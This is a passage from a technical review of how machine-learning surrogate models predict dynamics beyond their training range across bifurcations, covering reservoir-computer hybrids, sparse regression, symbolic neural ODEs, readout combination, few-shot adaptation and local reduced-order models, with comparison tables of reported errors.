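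Published intervals for tipping times usually assume that the fitted model has the right form. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) estimated a collapse in 2069, with a 95 per cent interval from 2034 to 2128. The interval comes from 1,000 simulations of the fitted model, so it includes uncertainty in the fit but not the possibility that a different model describes the ocean.

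*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) tested its method on a climate model in which the AMOC is known to collapse in model year 1758. For suitable locations along latitude 34° south, the middle half of the distribution of estimates included that year. The same analysis gave inconsistent results along the RAPID and OSNAP sections, the two Atlantic sections where observing programmes operate.

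### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it signals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in p | Training range | Use outside that range | Errors inside the range; how large the error is |
| Distance in state space | Training states and a calibrated threshold | Unfamiliar states | A surrogate that stays in a familiar but wrong regime |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained surrogates | Predictions that the data leave open | Errors that all members share; unrecorded parameter changes that members ignore |
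| Conformal intervals | Calibration cases like those in use | Typical size of the error | Shifts outside the calibration range; local failures hidden by the average |
| Residuals | New measurements of the real system | Actual prediction errors | Untried parameter values; small errors that change the regime |
| Stability analysis | A differentiable surrogate | Bifurcations of the model's fixed points and cycles | Errors of the model itself; most global bifurcations |
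| G(p) | Many networks, with data on both sides of the transition | Rapid changes of the observed dynamics | Transitions outside the sampled range or closer together than the training values |
| Variance and correlation | A long, consistent record of a slowly forced system | Slower recovery from disturbances | Transitions under fast forcing or strong noise; which state follows |
| Trained classifiers | Simulated series with and without transitions | An approaching transition and sometimes its type | Types absent from training; they also give false alarms on unfamiliar data |

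## Tests of methods that extend the usable range

The training data don't constrain a surrogate outside the training range, so any method that extends the usable range has to add information, such as known physics, a form for the equations, a relation between models trained at different parameter values, or more data. Sparse coupling and feature splitting, discussed earlier, add assumptions about form. Some researchers instead train a separate model for each regime.

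### Hybrids with an imperfect physical model

In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel and Ott (2022) first tested how far a reservoir computer extrapolates without physical knowledge. The control parameter drifted during each run, and the reservoir received a steadily rising signal in place of the parameter's value. In their first Lorenz test, ρ drifted from about 154 to 162 during training. The real system is periodic in this range and becomes chaotic at about ρ = 166. The predictions were still periodic at ρ ≈ 169 but had become chaotic by ρ ≈ 172, and from then on their distribution was close to the true one.

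In a second test, ρ drifted by about 0.1 during training, which ended at ρ = 165.6. The reservoirs failed to predict the transition, although it was only 0.4 away. Distance relative to the training range explains this failure better than absolute distance, since the transition lay about half a training range away in the first test and four in the second. Adding random forcing to the second system made the prediction succeed, because the forcing pushed the state off its periodic orbit and provided data on the surrounding vector field.

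Success also depended on how Patel and Ott chose the reservoir's settings. With the settings that gave the longest accurate forecasts, the reservoir missed the transition even in the first test. The successful settings also had to reproduce the distribution of states over a long stretch of earlier data, which can be checked without data from beyond the transition.

The purely learned model failed at the subcritical Hopf bifurcation of the Lorenz system. Its training data covered noisy motion around a fixed point as ρ rose from about 15 to 22.5. The model correctly predicted that the fixed point would become unstable, but its trajectories then diverged instead of settling onto the chaotic attractor, which lies far from the training states.

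Patel and Ott then added a conventional model, the Lorenz equations with σ and β at twice their true values. This model is of little use alone, because its fixed points stay stable up to ρ ≈ 41.5, above every value in the test. In the hybrid, the output layer receives the reservoir state, the current state and the conventional model's prediction for the next step. Training minimises

(average squared one-step error) + λ‖W − P‖²,

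where W is the output matrix and P is the matrix that simply copies the conventional prediction. Where the data do not constrain W, the hybrid therefore stays close to the conventional model. Over 99 per cent of 2,000 hybrid predictions left the fixed point, and they then stayed bounded and moved much like the true system. Many of them left too late.

The test favoured the hybrid. Over a short time step, the true change in x is half the change the conventional model predicts, the change in y is the same, and the change in z differs by a multiple of z. A fixed linear combination of the current state and the conventional model's prediction therefore corrects both wrong coefficients almost exactly at every ρ. The conventional model also used the true ρ, which the reservoir alone never received. A missing nonlinear term that matters only far from the training states would be much harder to correct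 with a hybrid, because neither the conventional model nor the training data would supply it.

### Sparse regression with parameter terms

A modeller who knows roughly what form the equations take can fit their coefficients directly. Nicolaou, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven discovery and extrapolation of parameterized pattern-forming dynamics*, introduced a method called SINDyCP, which multiplies each candidate function of the state by each candidate function of the parameter. With x and x³ as state functions and 1 and p as parameter functions, the model is

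dx/dt = (c₁ + c₂p)x + (c₃ + c₄p)x³.

The method fits the coefficients by least squares, removes those with magnitudes below a threshold and refits the rest. For the pitchfork it should leave only c₂ = 1 and c₃ = −1, and the formula then applies at any p.

The number of parameter functions sets the minimum number of parameter values needed for training. Nicolaou and colleagues tested this on the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, a model of oscillating patterns with parameters b and c. With the parameter functions 1, b and c, each state function has three coefficients, so the fit needs at least three pairs of b and c values. In the experiment, fits to two runs failed, and good fits needed at least three.

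Nicolaou and colleagues tested a model that lacked a needed term. They simulated a chemical reaction that can oscillate, using six supply concentrations C between 0.826 and 0.866, where every disturbance dies away, and fitted a model with only linear terms. The trace of the model's Jacobian is 0.402 − 0.513C, which puts the Hopf bifurcation at C = 0.784, where the trace reaches zero. The true bifurcation is at 0.787, so the error is about 8 per cent of the distance between it and the nearest training value.

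Beyond the bifurcation, however, the model predicted the dynamics poorly. Oscillations in a linear model grow without limit because no nonlinear term stops them. Adding cubic terms did not help because the training disturbances decayed too quickly to determine the cubic coefficients. Nicolaou and colleagues obtained an accurate model of the oscillations only by training on data from beyond the Hopf point.

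They also tested the method on the Swift–Hohenberg equation, which describes how stripes and other patterns form. The coefficients of its linear, cubic and quintic terms depend on a parameter ε. For ε between 1 and 3, every training run decays to zero. At ε = 0, the equation also has localised states, which are patches of pattern with quiet surroundings. The table gives the fitted coefficients at ε = 0 for two training ranges and two levels of measurement noise. R² measures how well each model fits the rates of change, and 1 is a perfect fit.

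| Training range of ε | Noise | Cubic coefficient | Quintic coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | None | 1.791 | −0.758 | |
| 1 to 3 | 0.01 | 1.702 | −0.684 | 0.9999 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.05 | 1.128 | +0.112 | 0.9977 |
| −2 to 1 | 0.01 | 1.793 | −0.760 | 0.9999 |
| −2 to 1 | 0.05 | 1.809 | −0.760 | 0.9989 |

With little noise, the model trained on decaying runs predicted the localised states and closely reproduced their bifurcations. With more noise, the quintic coefficient had the wrong sign at ε = 0, so a term that should limit growth increased it. R² fell by only 0.002, so the error was hard to detect from the quality of the fit.

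*Symbolic Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that builds polynomials by repeatedly multiplying weighted sums of its inputs, without needing a fixed list of terms. Training fits this network first to estimated rates of change and then to whole trajectories. The network is then frozen, and a second, ordinary network learns the remaining error.

Li and colleagues tested a model that combines a symbolic network with an ordinary neural network on a reaction–diffusion equation, under stronger external forcing than in training. With 100 training runs, the model's mean squared error was 0.0006. The error rose to 0.18 without the symbolic network and to 0.41 without the ordinary network. A DeepONet had an error of 27.5. With 1,000 training runs, the full model's error fell to 0.000003, but 3 per cent measurement noise raised it to 0.53.

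In the same equation, the symbolic network learned −0.0083s + 0.0046 instead of the reaction term 0.01s², where s is the concentration, because the reaction term had little effect on the training data. The substitute worked well enough in the region tested, but at s = 5 it gives −0.04, while the true term is 0.25. The ordinary network can correct this error only where it has data.

Li and colleagues also show plots in which their method extrapolates better than DeepONet near three kinds of bifurcation. The true equations are all polynomials, which suits the symbolic network, and the Hopf test included training data from both sides of the bifurcation. The saddle-node test is harder to interpret because the paper gives the wrong critical values for its equation, ds/dt = u + 2.5s − s³, where u is the control parameter. It gives them as u = ±2.28, but the bifurcations are at u = ±1.52. If training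 avoided only values near ±2.28, the training data may have included the transition.

Both methods need variables in which the equations are short. *Sparse Identification for bifurcating phenomena in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2025) looks for such variables in fluid flows by combining sparse regression with neural networks that compress the flow.

### Combining trained readouts

A modeller can also leave the equations open and assume that good models at different parameter values are related in a simple way. Chen and Inubushi (2026), in *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization*, do this for reservoir computers. When a recorded system drives a suitable reservoir for long enough, the reservoir's state r comes to depend only on the system's state x, so that r = s_p(x). This is generalised synchronisation. If different states x always produce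 different states r, the function s_p has an inverse ω_p, which recovers x from r exactly. Feeding ω_p(r) back into the reservoir gives

r(next) = F(ω_p(r), r),

which reproduces the real system's dynamics in the reservoir's coordinates. The update rule F is the same at every p, so only the readout ω_p has to change.

In practice, Chen and Inubushi train a linear readout at each of two parameter values, p_a and p_b, and combine their weights:

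W_θ = (1 − θ)W_a + θW_b.

The combined readout W_θ is the readout for p = p_a + θ(p_b − p_a). Values of θ between 0 and 1 interpolate, and values outside that range extrapolate. Unlike the parameter input of Kong and colleagues, W_θ changes the matrix that carries the closed-loop state forward.

Let ε_a and ε_b be the largest errors of the two trained readouts, h the distance between p_a and p_b, and C the largest second derivative of the ideal readout with respect to p. Chen and Inubushi prove that the error of the combined readout is at most

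|1 − θ|ε_a + |θ|ε_b + (C/2)h²|θ(θ − 1)|.

With readouts trained at ρ = 23 and 24, the bound is ε_a + 2ε_b + C at ρ = 25 and 4ε_a + 5ε_b + 10C at ρ = 28. If the three constants stay the same, training at 20 and 24 instead gives ε_a + 2ε_b + 16C at ρ = 28. The wider spacing therefore gives a smaller bound at ρ = 28 unless the ideal readout's curvature in p is large relative to the readout errors.

Users usually cannot calculate the bound, because they do not know the ideal readout. The errors ε_a and ε_b must cover reservoir states that occur only at the new parameter value, so a small training error does not guarantee that they are small. The theorem also assumes that ω_p varies smoothly across the bifurcation. Near the critical value, even a small readout error can put the surrogate in the wrong regime, for the reasons given earlier for vector-field errors.

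The first two tests use one-variable equations. For dx/dt = p + x², Chen and Inubushi trained on transients at p = −0.01 and −0.007 that approach the stable fixed point. The combined readouts also reproduced the unstable fixed point and the movement of both points towards their merger at p = 0. For the pitchfork, they trained only at p = −0.1 and −0.07 and predicted that the origin loses stability and two stable states appear. In both tests the bifurcation is at θ = 3.3.

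For the Lorenz system, they trained on four transients, two at ρ = 23 and two at ρ = 24, all of which end at the stable fixed points. The combined reservoir produced chaos at higher ρ. The table compares the predicted and true distributions of x using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q are identical. Two runs of the true equations at the same ρ have a divergence of 0.00007 because the runs are finite.

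| ρ | θ | Divergence | Relative to two real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.00006 | 0.9 |
| 26 | 3 | 0.00046 | 6.4 |
| 27 | 4 | 0.00052 | 7.3 |
| 28 | 5 | 0.00154 | 22 |

At ρ = 25, the prediction is as close to the true data as another real run would be. The deviation then grows but is still small at ρ = 28. This measure leaves out y, z and the order of events. Both training values of ρ also lie in the range of transient chaos, as in the successful Lorenz tests of transformers and Neural ODEs, so the result does not show that the method could predict chaos from data below ρ = 13.93.

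### Choosing where to add training runs

The Swift–Hohenberg table also shows that the placement of training runs matters. At the higher noise level, moving the same number of runs from ε between 1 and 3 to ε between −2 and 1 reduced the error in the cubic coefficient from 0.66 to 0.02. Part of this gain comes from interpolation, since the test value ε = 0 lies inside the second range. Nicolaou and colleagues fixed both ranges in advance, so the comparison shows the benefit of sampling near a transition but does not test adaptive sampling.

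An adaptive procedure would use each result to choose the next parameter value. Suppose a flow is steady at one Reynolds number and oscillates at another 50 units higher, with a single transition in between. A run at the midpoint shows which half contains the transition. Repeating this for a total of six runs narrows the gap to about 0.8, which would take 63 evenly spaced runs. Using a surrogate's predicted critical value instead of the midpoint may save further runs.

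The search reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of runs, because runs close to the critical value have to be much longer. If several attractors coexist, the search also needs runs from several initial conditions at each parameter value. A surrogate with a false bifurcation could concentrate most of the runs around the wrong parameter value. Keeping some runs evenly spaced guards against this.

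### Adapting to a few new trajectories

A surrogate can adapt to a new regime if a short recording from it exists. *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called CoDA. It uses the affine form that Trede and colleagues analyse, written here as θ = θ_c + Wξ, where ξ holds the latent features. For a new system, CoDA freezes θ_c and W and fits only ξ, which contains at most two numbers in the paper's experiments.

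The table gives errors for the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in units of 0.00001. LEADS trains an extra network for each system, and MAML learns shared starting weights that need only a few steps of further training.

| Method | Training systems | New systems, 1 trajectory | New systems, 5 trajectories | New systems, 10 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDA | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
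| LEADS | 3.70 | 47.6 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| MAML | 60.3 | 3,150 | 239 | 173 |

CoDA can adapt to a new system from one trajectory because it fits only two numbers, while the other methods adjust many more weights. This restriction also means that CoDA cannot represent a regime that needs weights outside the family θ_c + Wξ, however much data the user adds. When Kirchmeyer and colleagues adapted it to 2,601 parameter pairs, the error was very low between the training values, still low just outside them, and higher farther away.

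This test did not cross a bifurcation, because Lotka–Volterra populations cycle at all positive parameter values. Near a bifurcation, what the new trajectory contains would matter more, because a recording of a system at rest on a fixed point may not be enough to determine even two numbers.

An adapted surrogate uses data from the regime it predicts, so its accuracy there does not show that it could have predicted the regime beforehand. In *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026), most methods, including the paper's own, forecast poorly under unseen conditions without adaptation, and the paper's method became accurate after adapting to a small amount of new data. Adaptation is useful for a machine that has already moved to a new setting, but it cannot predict a collapse in advance, because the data it needs would come from after the collapse.

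### Separate models for each regime

A single smooth map from p to a model can fit poorly at a bifurcation, so one can divide the parameter range and fit a model to each part. *A Localized Reduced-Order Modeling Approach for PDEs with Bifurcating Solutions* (2018) does this for simulations of fluids and other continuous media. The method groups known solutions by similarity and extracts a small set of typical patterns, called a basis, from each group. For a new parameter value, it uses a rule to select one basis, then solves for the combination of patterns that best satisfies the original equations. Unlike most surrogates discussed so far, it still needs those equations.

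Hess, Quaini and Rozza (2020), in *A Comparison of Reduced-Order Modeling Approaches Using Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the approach on flow through a channel with a narrowing. At low Reynolds numbers the jet behind the narrowing is symmetric. Above a pitchfork bifurcation it bends towards the upper or the lower wall, and both flows are stable. The 72 known solutions were divided into eight groups. Using the basis of the nearest known solution produced jumps where one group met the next. Letting neighbouring groups share solutions reduced the average error about tenfold.

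Local bases with a trained selection rule were more than ten times as accurate as one basis for the whole range. But a neural network that predicted the coefficients of a single shared basis was consistently more accurate than the local bases, so splitting the range was not necessary in this case.

Near a pitchfork bifurcation, a small error in where a rule switches between models can cause a much larger error in the predicted state. Suppose one model correctly gives x = 0 for negative p and another correctly gives x = √p for positive p. If the rule switches at p = 0.01 instead of 0, the predicted state jumps from 0 to 0.1, while the true state changes continuously. Reducing the jump tenfold requires placing the switch a hundred times more accurately.

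Coexisting solutions cause a further problem, because the parameter alone cannot determine which one to predict. *Data-Driven Enhanced Model Reduction for Bifurcating Models in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2022), a later study of the same channel, included both bent flows in the training data. The nearest-solution rule had an average error of 5 per cent and found only one of the two flows near the bifurcation, partly because one group contained solutions from both branches. Hess, Quaini and Rozza then trained two networks, one for each branch, to select the basis with the lowest error. This reduced the average error to 0.48 per cent, close to the 0.41 per cent that the best possible selection would give.

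This method gives both steady flows but does not predict which one a given starting state will reach. To predict that, the rule would need the state as an input as well as the parameter. In the divertor plasma described earlier, a rule based only on density would remove the hysteresis loop, because it would always select the same branch at a given density.

A single model can sometimes cover both sides of a pitchfork bifurcation. *Latent Dynamics Graph Convolutional Networks for model order reduction* (2026) reproduces the bifurcation diagram of a similar channel flow with one model, but leaves recovering coexisting solutions to later work. *Surrogate normal-forms for the numerical bifurcation and stability analysis of Navier-Stokes flows* uses continuation software to follow the stable and unstable solution branches of one learned model.

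Separate models have the advantage that each can build in the known behaviour of its regime. Hess and colleagues also fitted a linear model to an endlessly oscillating flow in a closed cavity. In such a model, an oscillation whose eigenvalue has magnitude 0.999 shrinks to 37 per cent of its amplitude after 1,000 steps, while one whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1.001 grows 2.7-fold. They set the magnitude of every eigenvalue to exactly 1, and the oscillation kept its amplitude over long runs. The same correction would produce a false oscillation at lower values of the control parameter, where the real flow is steady. Switching correctly between models therefore depends on knowing where each regime ends, which again requires data from both sides of the bifurcation.
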